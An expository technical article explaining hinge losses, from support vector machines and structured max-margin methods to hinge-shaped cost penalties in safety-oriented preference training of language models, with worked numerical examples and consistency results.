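# Hinge Penalties and Risk Thresholds: From Margin Losses to Safety Training

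## What a hinge penalty is and where it enters safety training

A hinge penalty is a term in a training objective that stays at zero while some quantity is on the right side of a limit, and grows in a straight line once the quantity crosses it. The quantity may be a classifier's lead for the right answer, the estimated harm in a chatbot's reply, or the average of that harm over many replies. The function underneath is the same each time:

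max(0, z)

The function max(0, z) is zero for negative z and equal to z otherwise. Mathematicians often write it (z)+, and people who build neural networks call it ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. Its graph follows the horizontal axis up to zero, then bends and rises with a slope of one.

Replacing z with cost minus limit turns the function into a threshold penalty. With a limit of 2, costs of −5 and 1.9 both give 0, a cost of 2.5 gives 0.5, and a cost of 6 gives 4. The objective multiplies the penalty by a weight, λ, which sets how much one unit of violation counts relative to the other training goals.

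The older use, in classification, has the opposite sign. The margin is the right answer's score minus a wrong answer's score. Hinge loss is max(0, 1 − margin) and is best known from support vector machines, classifiers that look for the widest gap between two classes. A margin of 3 gives no loss, but a margin of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.5 even though the right answer already scores higher, because the margin is below 1.

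### The flat part, the corner and the slope

Two other common losses make the hinge's peculiarities easier to see. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, plot all three on one axis as ways of training language models. Some values, with m for the margin:

| m | Hinge: max(0, 1 − m) | Squared: (m − 1)² | Logistic: log(1 + exp(−m)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
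| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 0.05 |

In the bottom row, where the margin is 3, the hinge loss and its slope are both zero, so the example has no influence on the next training step. The logistic loss is small there but still slopes downward, so training can always reduce it a little by increasing the margin. Tang and colleagues point out that when the data are perfectly separable, the scores can grow without bound. The squared loss penalises a margin of 3 as heavily as a margin of −1, so a squared penalty on a limit usually applies only on the wrong side of the limit, as in max(0, 1 − m)².

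With that repair, the squared penalty also has a flat region, so the remaining difference is the slope. The slope of a squared penalty is proportional to the violation. If a cost exceeds its limit by 5, the slope is 10. If it exceeds the limit by 0.01, the slope is only 0.02, and almost any gain elsewhere in the objective outweighs it. A hinge with weight 1 has a slope of 1 in both cases, so reducing a small violation counts as much per unit as reducing a large one, and one very bad example does not dominate the rest as it would after squaring.

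The corner is mostly a technical nuisance. The hinge has no derivative exactly at the limit, so optimisers use a subgradient there, which is any slope between those of the two sides. The corner also means that a cost just under the limit adds no penalty. There is therefore no incentive to keep a safe distance from the limit, and a small error in measuring the cost can put such a case on the wrong side.

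### How a language model learns from preferences

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response y. It does this one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the token probabilities. In this kind of training, the model is called the policy, written π(y|x). The reference policy, π_ref, is a fixed earlier version of the model, usually one already trained on good example answers.

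Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then has two stages, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes as the standard recipe. First, people choose between two responses to the same prompt x, which yields a preference pair made up of a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. A separate network, the reward model r(x, y), learns to give preferred responses higher scores. Training usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers y⁺ with probability σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). If y⁺ scores 2 points higher than y⁻, this probability is about 88%.

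In the second stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximise

average reward − β · KL(π, π_ref)

KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy, and β sets how heavily the objective penalizes that movement. Without this term, the policy could drift towards text for which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate reward model. The objective above has a known best solution, in which π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving this for the reward gives β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt and that awkward term cancels. What remains is a gap that the policy and its reference determine by themselves:

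ρ = log(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x))

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, minimises the average over all pairs of

−log σ(βρ)

This is the logistic loss from the table, with βρ as the margin. At the start of training the policy equals its reference, so ρ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the policy then doubles the probability of y⁺ and halves that of y⁻, ρ rises to about 1.39, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.63. RLHF has since become one of a broader set of methods for training models after their first, general training, as Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

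None of this separates helpfulness from harm. If someone asks a chatbot how to become a serial killer, a thorough answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful, and a single overall ranking can't record both judgments. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore had people rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and label a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They used the harmlessness data to train a cost model, C(x, y), which gives more harmful responses higher scores. Training sets zero as the boundary, so a positive cost means a response is unsafe and a negative cost means it is safe.

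### Three places for the hinge

A hinge can sit on the score gap between two responses:

loss = max(0, γ − M)

Here M is the policy's gap in favour of the preferred response, and γ is the size at which training should stop widening that gap. The definition of M varies. Tang and colleagues use βρ with a target of 1, which is DPO with a hinge in place of its logistic loss. The version in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) compares log-probabilities with no reference policy and adds a separate term that keeps good responses likely. *RePO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) first divides each log-probability by the length of the response. It also proves that multiplying the margin by an ever larger factor turns the logistic loss's gradual weighting of pairs into the hinge's on–off switch at γ.

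If the preferred response is safe and the rejected one is harmful, this becomes a safety penalty, but it only compares the two responses. With plain log-probabilities, a gap of log 10 means that the safe response is ten times as likely as the harmful one, whether their probabilities are 0.5 and 0.05 or 0.0005 and 0.00005. In the second case, nearly all the probability is on other responses, and the formula doesn't limit how harmful those are.

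The cost model makes an absolute limit possible. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, place the hinge on the cost of each response, with the limit at zero:

average reward − β · KL(π, π_ref) − λ · average of max(0, C(x, y))

The average of these hinges can be zero only if every response the policy might give has a cost of zero or less. If λ can grow without bound, a policy that might give any response over the limit eventually scores worse than one that always stays within it. Peng and colleagues use this argument to prove that their formula is equivalent to a constraint on each response.

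Swapping the order of the hinge and the average gives a different penalty. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, average the costs first and keep λ fixed:

average reward − β · KL(π, π_ref) − λ · max(0, average of C(x, y) − d)

where d is the limit. The swap looks minor, and a two-prompt example from Peng and colleagues shows why it isn't. One response has a cost of −10 and the other a cost of 5. Their average is −2.5, so with d = 0 a hinge on the average is zero and the harmful response goes unpenalised. Hinges on the individual costs are 0 and 5, which average 2.5. Peng and colleagues call the cancellation "safety compensation": very safe responses pay for unsafe ones. Because the hinge curves only upward, the average of the hinges is never smaller than the hinge of the average, and at equal weight the per-response penalty is never the more lenient of the two.

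A Lagrange multiplier contains no hinge, although it can look like a third kind of cost penalty. Dai and colleagues subtract λ times the signed gap between the average cost and the limit from the objective, and adjust λ during training. In the example above, the signed gap is −2.5, so the term adds 2.5λ to the objective as a credit for being safer than necessary, whereas a hinge would add nothing.

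Dai and colleagues began with a limit on every response, then switched to a limit on the average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that every possible response is safe. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) still starts from the averaged form and describes newer methods by how they alter it. Pandit and colleagues defend the averaged form by arguing that a per-response limit leads to brittle optimisation against the single worst response. That objection applies more to a strict maximum than to an average of hinges, which training can estimate from ordinary samples, though those samples seldom include the rare responses that are most worrying.

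### What "safety guarantee" can mean

Papers on hinge penalties often use the word "guarantee" for claims of very different strength. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count seven common ways to formulate a safety constraint, and whether a trained system satisfies the constraint is a separate question. Five meanings of "guarantee" matter for hinge penalties.

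1. *The ideal optimum meets the limit.* Pandit and colleagues prove that a policy which solves their penalised problem perfectly exceeds the limit on average cost by at most a chosen small amount, provided λ is large enough relative to the range of the rewards. A real training run stops somewhere short of the perfect solution, and the theorem does not cover that place.

2. *The average response meets the limit.* This is the expected-cost constraint. It depends on the mix of prompts as well as on the policy, so a model that satisfies it on everyday questions may fail it on a set of hostile ones.

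3. *Every response meets the limit.* Taken literally this is close to unattainable, since a language model that samples from its full vocabulary gives some probability, however tiny, to practically any text. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, make the related point that safety training makes harmful output rarer without ruling it out. A chance constraint, one of the seven forms in the survey by Wachi and colleagues, is more modest and caps the probability of an unsafe outcome.

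4. *The trained model meets the limit, with stated confidence.* Here the claim is about the model that came out of training, and it rests on a statistical test. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, hold back some of the prompts, compute an upper bound on the finished model's average cost, and release the model only if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise the procedure returns "No Solution Found". At 95% confidence it should release a model that breaks the limit no more than one time in twenty. The quantity is still an average, so safety compensation can occur inside it.

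5. *The result holds under any allowed change of input.* A certificate of this kind, as *Robust Privacy* (2026) defines it for classifiers, proves that the prediction stays the same for every input within a given distance of the original. Some methods prove this outright, and others prove it up to a small failure probability that the user picks.

A claim can combine several of these. For instance, a limit on every response implies the same limit on the average, and a confidence level can apply to an average cost or to the probability of harm on one prompt. Nazeri and colleagues do the latter, using a standard interval for proportions. By their formula, if none of 1,000 sampled responses to a prompt is harmful, the probability of harm could still be as high as about 0.5%, at 99% confidence.

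Worst-case guarantees are harder to give for text than for images, because a computer can check whether an image classifier's prediction has stayed the same but not whether an answer is safe. *BarrierSteer* (2026), which steers a language model's internal states towards a region that looks safe, disclaims any worst-case guarantee for this reason. Such a guarantee would require a classifier that agreed with real safety on all possible prompts and responses, and safety data are finite. The cost model C has the same weakness. A cost below zero means that a trained network scored the response as safe, so any guarantee about C covers that score rather than whether the response is actually safe.

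## How margin losses grew from two classes to structured outputs

The hinge loss comes from the problem of drawing a straight boundary between two groups of points, which is much simpler than chatbot safety. A point might be a tumour described by a few measurements, or a scanned digit described by its pixels. A linear classifier multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds the results to a constant b, giving the score s(x) = w·x + b. It puts points with positive scores in one group and points with negative scores in the other. The label y is +1 if a point really belongs to the first group and −1 if it belongs to the second. The product y·s(x) is positive exactly when the classifier is right, and it is the two-class version of the margin.

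If a plane separates the groups perfectly, linear programming can find it by minimising a linear formula subject to linear inequalities. Real groups usually overlap, so Bennett and Mangasarian (1991), in *Robust Linear Programming Discrimination of Two Linearly Inseparable Sets*, gave every point a slack variable, an allowance for falling short of a score of 1 on its own side. They then minimised the sum of the two groups' average allowances. Their program finds a perfect boundary if one exists and otherwise returns a plane with the smallest average violation. Earlier linear programs needed extra normalising constraints that failed on some data.

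When the groups do separate, many planes bring every slack to zero, and nothing in this program favours one over another. Boser, Guyon and Vapnik (1992), in *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers*, chose the plane that lies furthest from the nearest points on either side. A point's distance from the plane is the size of its score divided by ‖w‖, the length of the weight vector. Multiplying w and b by ten makes every score ten times larger but leaves the plane where it was, so Boser and colleagues fixed the scale by giving the nearest points a score of 1 or −1. Those points then lie at a distance of 1/‖w‖, and the widest gap comes from this problem:

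minimise ‖w‖² subject to y·s(x) ≥ 1 for every training point

This is where the 1 in max(0, 1 − margin) comes from. It is only a unit of measurement. For example, if ‖w‖ is 0.5, a margin of 1 corresponds to a distance of 2.

Only the nearest points, which Boser and colleagues called supporting patterns, determine the plane. Removing any other point and retraining gives the same plane, with that point still on the correct side. So if we leave out each training point in turn and test the retrained classifier on it, the share of errors can't exceed the share of supporting patterns. But a single mislabelled digit near the boundary can move the whole plane, because the method minimises the worst loss rather than an average. Boser and colleagues used this sensitivity to clean the data, since the points with the most influence on the plane were often meaningless, and a person or a program could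 delete them. If the groups overlap, however, no plane meets the constraints.

### From slack variables to the hinge

Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, put slack and the wide gap into one objective. In its simplest form, with a slack ξᵢ for each training point i, the problem is

minimise ½‖w‖² + C · (sum of all ξᵢ)

subject to yᵢ·s(xᵢ) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

The parameter C sets how heavily violations are penalized, like the penalty weight λ in safety training. A large C reduces violations but narrows the margin.

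The hinge appears once the slack variables are gone. Hold w and b fixed and ask how large each ξᵢ should be. The constraints require it to be at least 1 − yᵢ·s(xᵢ) and at least 0. Since every unit of slack adds to the objective, the best choice is the smallest allowed value, which is the larger of those two numbers:

ξᵢ = max(0, 1 − yᵢ·s(xᵢ))

This is the hinge loss. Putting it back into the objective removes the constraints, and what remains is

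minimise ½‖w‖² + C · (sum of all max(0, 1 − yᵢ·s(xᵢ)))

The two problems have the same solutions for w and b. A penalty has replaced the limit on each training point. This penalty can be positive at the solution, so the trained classifier may break some of the original limits.

Cortes and Vapnik would have preferred to count violations. They could have done this by raising each slack to a power close to zero before summing, so that every positive slack contributed about 1. But minimising the number of training errors is in general NP-complete, which means that no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time. They summed the slacks themselves because 1 was the smallest power for which they had a unique solution and an efficient method. The hinge loss is therefore a surrogate for the error count, and it bounds that count from above because every point on the wrong side has a slack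 of at least 1. Statistical consistency is the separate question of whether minimising the surrogate also leads to the fewest errors on new data.

The early results came from reading handwritten digits. On a US Postal Service collection with 7,300 training and 2,000 test images, a linear boundary misread 12.0% of the test digits. Cortes and Vapnik then used kernels, which let the classifier work with products of pixels without listing them. With products of two pixels (degree 2), the error fell to 4.7%, and for degrees 3 to 7 it stayed between 4.2% and 4.4%. The degree-7 classifier worked in a space of about 10¹⁶ dimensions but relied on an average of only 190 support vectors (the later name for supporting patterns) per digit. LeNet1, a neural network designed for digits, misread 5.1%, and people misread 2.5%.

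On a larger set of 60,000 training images, the error was 1.1%. The benchmark's organisers found it remarkable that the method had no built-in knowledge of image geometry. It would have done equally well with the pixels shuffled into a fixed random order. These figures don't come from exactly the hinge loss, because Cortes and Vapnik squared the sum of the slacks in their experiments. The plain sum appears only in their appendix.

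### Several classes and rankings

To tell ten digits apart, Cortes and Vapnik trained ten separate classifiers, one per digit, and took the one with the highest output. Crammer and Singer (2001), in *On the Algorithmic Implementation of Multiclass Kernel-based Vector Machines*, trained all the classes in a single problem. Each class k has its own score s_k, and the correct class c should beat its closest rival by at least 1:

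loss = max(0, 1 + highest wrong score − s_c)

An older version by Weston and Watkins adds a penalty for every wrong class whose score comes too close to the correct one's. Suppose the margin is 1, the correct class scores 3, and the others score 2.5, 2.4 and −1. Crammer and Singer's loss is 0.5, because it counts only the closest rival. The older loss is 0.5 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.9. Both are at least 1 whenever the prediction is wrong, but the single-rival loss is never larger, so it is the tighter bound on the number of errors. The difference hardly matters with four classes, but with billions of possible answers, the sum could be enormous even if each answer came only slightly too close.

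Rankings need no correct class, only a statement that item a should come before item b. Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer (2000) used large margins for ordered categories, and Joachims (2002) used them to improve search engines from records of which results people clicked. The loss for one pair is

max(0, 1 − (s(a) − s(b)))

With linear scores, s(a) − s(b) is the score of the difference between the two items' features, so the task becomes a two-class problem in which each data point is a pair. Any constant in the scores cancels, much as the prompt-only term cancels in DPO. A ranking loss therefore doesn't distinguish a pair of good items from a pair of bad ones, and a hinge on pairs of language-model responses has the same limitation.

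A complete ordering of ten search results contains only 45 pairs, which is easy to handle. Tsochantaridis, Joachims and colleagues (2005) point out in *Large Margin Methods for Structured and Interdependent Output Variables* that such ranking methods need an outside procedure to supply a short list of candidates. When a sentence has a huge number of possible grammatical analyses, the short list may omit the one that the model wrongly scores highest.

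### Why worse answers need a larger margin

A structured output is an answer made of connected parts, such as the letters of a word or the branches of a parse tree, which shows how a sentence divides into phrases. Treating every complete answer as its own class is impractical because even an eight-letter word has 26⁸ possible spellings, about 209 billion. Tsochantaridis and colleagues instead score an answer by its parts. In their parsing example, each grammar rule has a weight, and a tree's score is the sum of the weights of the rules it uses, so a few thousand weights can score any tree.

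Answers of this kind can also be partly wrong. A spelling with one wrong letter is far more useful than one with eight, but Crammer and Singer's loss requires the same lead over both. In 2003, Taskar, Guestrin and Koller's *Max-Margin Markov Networks* made the required lead proportional to the number of wrong labels. The correct word then has to beat a spelling with one error by 1 and a spelling with eight errors by 8. This matches how people judge spellings, by the share of letters that are right. Taskar and colleagues also proved a bound on the error per label for new data that grows with the logarithm of the number of labels, whereas an earlier bound grew in proportion to the number of labels.

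Tsochantaridis and colleagues call this approach margin rescaling and set it against an alternative, slack rescaling. Let Δ be the number of errors in a wrong answer, and let the lead be the correct answer's score minus the wrong one's. For each wrong answer,

- margin rescaling charges Δ − lead
- slack rescaling charges Δ · (1 − lead)

and the loss is the largest charge, or zero if none is positive. Margin rescaling changes how far away a bad answer must be. Slack rescaling keeps the required lead at 1 and changes the price of falling short of it. Suppose the correct parse scores 10 and has two rivals:

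| | Score | Errors (Δ) | Lead | Fixed margin: 1 − lead | Margin rescaling: Δ − lead | Slack rescaling: Δ · (1 − lead) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival A | 9.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rival B | 7 | 5 | 3 | −2 | 2 | −10 |
| Loss | | | | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

Under margin rescaling, the loss is 2 and comes from B, even though B is already 3 points behind and the model nearly predicted A. The next training step will lower B's score further without specifically targeting A's. Under slack rescaling, the loss is 0.5 and comes from A. If B's score rose to 9.5, its loss under slack rescaling would be 2.5, five times A's, so this method still penalizes worse errors more heavily once they become plausible.

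Tsochantaridis and colleagues count B's dominance as a weakness of margin rescaling, because training effort can go to answers that nobody would confuse with the right one. They also object that margin rescaling depends on the units of error. Suppose each error counts as 2 instead of 1. Under slack rescaling, the loss in the example doubles to 1, and halving C restores the original problem exactly. Under margin rescaling, it rises from 2 to 10 − 3 = 7, and no change in C alone can undo that. Anyone who uses margin rescaling therefore has to choose the units of harm or error with the scale of the scores in mind.

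If the model's top answer is wrong, the correct answer's lead over it is zero or negative, so both losses are at least Δ. The average loss over the training set is therefore never lower than the average number of errors on that set, whatever the model's weights.

### Finding the worst rival without listing them all

The loss depends on the rival with the largest penalty, but checking 209 billion spellings for every word in a training set is impractical. Under margin rescaling, finding that rival is almost the same as making a prediction, except that each candidate's errors are added to its score before the highest total is chosen. In the parsing example, the correct parse has 10 + 0 = 10, A has 9.5 + 1 = 10.5 and B has 7 + 5 = 12. B has the highest total, so the loss is 12 − 10 = 2.

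When errors add up part by part, the usual prediction routine can find the output that most violates the margin. For a handwritten word, one adds 1 to the score of every wrong letter at each position, then runs the Viterbi algorithm, the standard routine for sequences. It moves through the word from left to right and, at each position, keeps only the best partial spelling ending in each possible letter. Slack rescaling is harder because it multiplies by the number of errors, and the product doesn't split into parts. Tsochantaridis and colleagues suggest finding the best answer for each possible number of errors and then comparing those answers.

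Their training method, a cutting-plane algorithm, repeats this search:

1. Start with no constraints for any example.
2. For each example, find the rival with the largest charge under the current weights.
3. If the charge exceeds the example's current slack by more than a chosen tolerance, add that rival to the example's list and solve the problem again using only the listed rivals.
4. Stop when a full pass through the examples adds nothing.

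At that point no rival, listed or not, breaks its constraint by more than the tolerance. Tsochantaridis and colleagues proved a limit on the number of rivals added. The limit depends on the number of examples, the tolerance, C, and the size of the features and errors, but not on the number of possible answers. The proof assumes that step 2 finds the worst rival. If the search misses it, the loop can stop while a serious violation remains. *Training Structural SVMs when Exact Inference is Intractable* covers cases where an exact search takes too much computation.

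Taskar and colleagues avoided the search by rewriting the problem with variables for single letters and pairs of neighbouring letters instead of whole words. An eight-letter word has 208 combinations of position and letter and 4,732 combinations of neighbouring letters, compared with 209 billion spellings. They proved that the smaller problem has the same solution as the larger one when the connections between labels form no loops, as in a word. Web pages that link to each other form loops, so the method is only approximate for them. The method also requires the error measure to split up in the same way as the scores, which rules out some common measures of parsing quality.

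### What the early experiments found

Taskar and colleagues tested their method on about 6,100 handwritten words from 150 people, training on roughly 600 words at a time and testing on the rest. With cubic kernels, it made 45% fewer letter errors than a conditional random field, a probabilistic sequence model that also uses neighbouring letters. Much of the improvement came from the kernels, which would have given the conditional random field an unmanageable number of parameters. When both models used linear features, the reduction was 16%.

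Their web-page experiment is a cleaner test of the margin itself. The models labelled pages from four computer science departments as course, faculty, student, project or other, with three departments used for training and the fourth for testing. Two models used the same words and links, but one was trained to maximise the probability of the correct labels and the other to maximise the margin. The margin version made 40% fewer errors, even though the linked pages form loops and its training was only approximate.

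Tsochantaridis and colleagues trained a parser on 4,098 newspaper sentences of at most ten words and tested it on 163. They measured quality by F1, which combines the share of predicted tree nodes that are correct with the share of correct nodes that the parser finds. For the two rescaled losses, they set Δ to 1 − F1.

| Training method | F1 on test sentences | Entire tree correct |
|---|---|---|
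| Standard probabilistic grammar | 86.0 | 55.2% |
| Fixed margin | 86.2 | 58.9% |
| Margin rescaling | 88.4 | 58.3% |
| Slack rescaling | 88.5 | 58.9% |

With a fixed margin, the parser got more whole trees right, but its F1 score hardly improved. Including F1 in the loss raised the score by more than two points. The two kinds of rescaling performed almost equally well, despite the theoretical objections to one of them. Training added between 7,000 and 8,100 constraints, about two per sentence.

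Rescaling made no difference in another of their experiments, which marked names of people, places and organisations in 300 Spanish news sentences. All three losses gave a test error of 5.1%. Most of the rivals that affected training had one wrong label, and with one error the three formulas are identical, as they are for rival A in the table above. The margin method's lead over a conditional random field was also small, 5.08% against 5.17%. Rescaling is therefore useful when the rivals that affect training differ widely in how wrong they are.

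### From labels to behaviour

A route across a landscape is a structured output too. Outdoor robots often plan with a cost map, which assigns a number to each patch of ground, and a planning program finds the route with the lowest total. Engineers used to set these numbers by hand and adjust them until the robot drove as intended. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) learned the numbers from a person's example routes. They wanted each example to have a lower total than every other route, by a margin that grows with the difference between the two routes. In the simplest case, that difference is the number of places the other route visits and the example doesn't.

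This is margin rescaling with routes in place of parse trees, and Ratliff and colleagues eliminated the slack variables as in the two-class case. To find the worst rival, they lowered the scores of places off the example route and ran an ordinary planner such as A*, which finds the route with the lowest total score. If the planner's route crosses more grass than the person's, training raises the score for grass and runs the planner again.

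The margin also rules out a trivial solution in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer someone's goals from their behaviour. If every place has zero reward, all routes are equally good, so the person's choice is technically optimal. But the chosen route doesn't beat the others by the required margin, so the hinge loss is positive.

Ratliff and colleagues proved a guarantee for a robot that meets one planning problem after another and, after each attempt, sees the route a person took, which counts as correct. If one fixed set of weights would satisfy all the margins, the total error over n problems grows only slightly faster than the square root of n, so the average error per problem tends to zero. If every wrong route had the same required margin, the bound would be much weaker and would get worse as the map grew. Error here means difference from the person's route, so the guarantee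 also holds for a robot that faithfully copies a dangerous driver.

The experiments were mostly visual demonstrations. The system followed roads in a different part of a satellite image after training on a single route along a road, and it kept to the trees after training on a single route under cover. In another test, with laser measurements taken from a helicopter, the learned routes avoided buildings and grass and often matched the person's closely. Ratliff and colleagues used a squared penalty here, as did Cortes and Vapnik, and Tsochantaridis and colleagues in their parsing test, so these results support the idea of a margin more than the hinge's constant slope.

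For comparison, they trained a classifier to predict the person's next move from the surroundings. It was right 70% to 85% of the time, but the complete routes were poor. Labelling areas by hand as low-cost or high-cost worked somewhat better, but it still produced worse routes than maximum-margin planning, even though the labeller had already seen the cost maps that the margin method had learned.

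## What has been proved about minimising a hinge loss

Training lowers the average hinge loss on a set of examples, but the goal is to reduce the number of mistakes on new ones. Several theorems relate the two, each under its own assumptions.

The average hinge loss is never lower than the share of errors, because every error has a loss of at least 1, as with the slack variables. This is the simplest connection between the two, and proving it takes no statistics. If the average loss over 1,000 examples is 0.03, at most 30 of them are wrong. There may be far fewer, since a single example with a margin of −29 has a loss of 30, which gives the same average if all the others have zero loss.

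This bound covers only the examples in the average, and *A note on margin-based loss functions in classification* (2004) points out that it can't explain how well a classifier trained this way performs statistically. Some upper bounds are useless to minimise. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) gives the example of a loss that equals exp(−2m) when the margin m is zero or negative and exp(−m) when it is positive. This loss is at least 1 on every error and falls as the margin grows. Yet if one label has a probability of 60% and the other 40%, the score with the lowest expected loss is 0, which favours neither label.

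### From training examples to new ones

A generalisation bound limits the error rate on new data by what happened on the training data. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, trace such bounds for linear classifiers back to 1999. In their setting the weight vector has length 1 and no input lies further than 1 from the origin, so the margin is a distance. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples, a version from 2002 guarantees that

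error rate on new data ≤ share of training points with margin at most γ + c · √(1/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n)

The first term on the right counts near misses as well as errors, so it never falls as γ increases. The fraction 1/(γ²n) falls as γ increases, because a wide gap is harder to achieve by luck. The last fraction grows with the confidence required, and c is a constant the theorem doesn't specify. With 10,000 examples, γ = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the square root is about 0.10. With γ = 0.01 it is about 1, which makes the bound useless.

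The bound doesn't depend on the number of measurements per example, which helps to explain how Cortes and Vapnik's digit classifier could work in 10¹⁶ dimensions. The proof in *Near-Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Support Vector Machines* (2020) avoids this dependence by randomly compressing the data into fewer dimensions and moving each plane to a nearby point on a grid. These steps rarely change a margin by more than γ/2, so most points with a margin above γ stay on the correct side. The grid holds finitely many planes, so with enough examples, each plane's error rate on new data is close to its error rate on the training data. A wider margin allows a coarser grid, which requires fewer examples.

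The bound also gives a reason for the two terms in the support vector machine's objective. A training point with a margin of ½ or less has a hinge loss of at least ½, so if the average loss is 0.01, at most 2% of the points can have such a margin. These points are on the wrong side of the plane or within 1/(2‖w‖) of it, because a point's distance from the plane is its score divided by ‖w‖. A low hinge loss therefore keeps the first term of the bound small, and a small ‖w‖ allows a larger γ.

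The square root in the 2002 bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, even if no training point has a margin of γ or less. Separate bounds for that case shrink faster, roughly in proportion to 1/n. Larsen and Schalburg proved a single bound that covers both that case and the case where some points have margins of γ or less. Their bound matches a known lower bound up to a constant, so no bound that uses only the margin, the share of points below it, the sample size and the confidence level can be much tighter.

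All of this assumes that training examples and new examples are drawn independently from the same source. Prompts written to break a chatbot come from a different source than everyday questions, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

### The best classifier for two classes

Even unlimited data can't remove every error, because two patients with identical measurements may have different diagnoses. Let η be the probability that an input's label is +1. The best classifier predicts +1 when η is above ½ and −1 when it is below. A loss is calibrated if minimising its expected value leads to this classifier.

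For a score s between −1 and 1, the expected hinge loss is

η(1 − s) + (1 − η)(1 + s) = 1 − (2η − 1)s

Between s = −1 and s = 1 the expected loss is a straight line, so its minimum is at s = 1 if η is above ½ and at s = −1 if η is below ½. With η = 0.7, the expected loss is 1.4 at s = −1, 1 at s = 0 and 0.6 at s = 1. At s = 2 it rises to 0.9, because the 70% of cases with label +1 already had no loss at s = 1 and the other 30% now have more.

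Zhang (2004), in *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, and Bartlett and colleagues extended this to classifiers that only come close to the minimum:

error rate − lowest possible error rate ≤ expected hinge loss − lowest possible expected hinge loss

A classifier whose expected hinge loss is within 0.02 of the minimum thus has an error rate at most 2 percentage points above that of the best classifier. For the squared hinge, the left side of the inequality is squared, so the same 0.02 gap guarantees only that the error rate is within about 14 percentage points of the best.

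Bartlett and colleagues proved that a convex loss is calibrated exactly when its derivative at a margin of zero exists and is negative. The hinge loss meets this condition because its corner is at 1, and any other positive position would also work. The exponential example above fails because its corner is at zero. A hinge moved to zero, max(0, −margin), also fails, since scoring every input 0 brings the loss to zero without classifying anything.

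These results assume that the score can be any function of the input, but real models are more restricted. Suppose 90% of examples have x = 1 and label +1, the other 10% have x = 20 and label −1, and the score must be w·x with a single weight w. Any positive w is wrong 10% of the time, but the average hinge loss is lowest at w = −0.05, where it is 0.945 and the classifier is wrong 90% of the time. Raising w to 1 would remove the majority's loss, but each point at x = 20 would then have a loss of 21. A neural network is far more flexible, but it still can't represent every function, and its training may stop short of the minimum. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) develops bounds for specific sets of functions to account for the restrictions on real models.

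### Three classes and no majority

With three classes, the hinge loss can fail even when the scores are unrestricted. Suppose an input belongs to class 1 with probability 0.4 and to classes 2 and 3 with probability 0.3 each, so the best guess is class 1. If all three scores are equal, no class leads, and Crammer and Singer's loss is 1 whatever the label.

Now raise the first score by a, where a is at most 1. The loss falls to 1 − a for the 40% of cases in class 1 and rises to 1 + a for the other 60%:

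0.4(1 − a) + 0.6(1 + a) = 1 + 0.2a

Giving the most probable class a lead raises the expected loss here, and giving class 2 or 3 a lead raises it more. The minimum is therefore where all the scores are equal, and the prediction depends on how the program breaks ties. With any number of classes, a lead reduces the loss only when the leading class is correct, so it lowers the expected loss only if that class has a probability above one half. *Fisher Consistency of Multicategory Support Vector Machines* (Liu, 2007) reviews which multi-class versions of the hinge have this problem and proposes repairs, such as limiting the range of the scores.

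Weston and Watkins's older loss, which adds up the penalties for all wrong classes, handles this example correctly. Its expected value falls from 2 to 2 − 0.2a as class 1 takes the lead. But with probabilities of 0.48, 0.42 and 0.10, the expected value is lowest when the first two scores are tied and the third is 1 lower. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* has negative results for the hinge in both designs, but it proves useful bounds for the older design with a squared hinge.

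Structured outputs rarely have a majority answer. If each letter of an eight-letter word is 90% certain, independently of the others, the most likely spelling has a probability of only 43%. In *On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses*, Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach (2021) studied margin rescaling, which demands a larger lead over worse answers. They proved that, without a majority answer, it still leads to the lowest expected error only if the error measure is a distance and, for any three answers, some answer (possibly one of the three) lies exactly between each pair of them.

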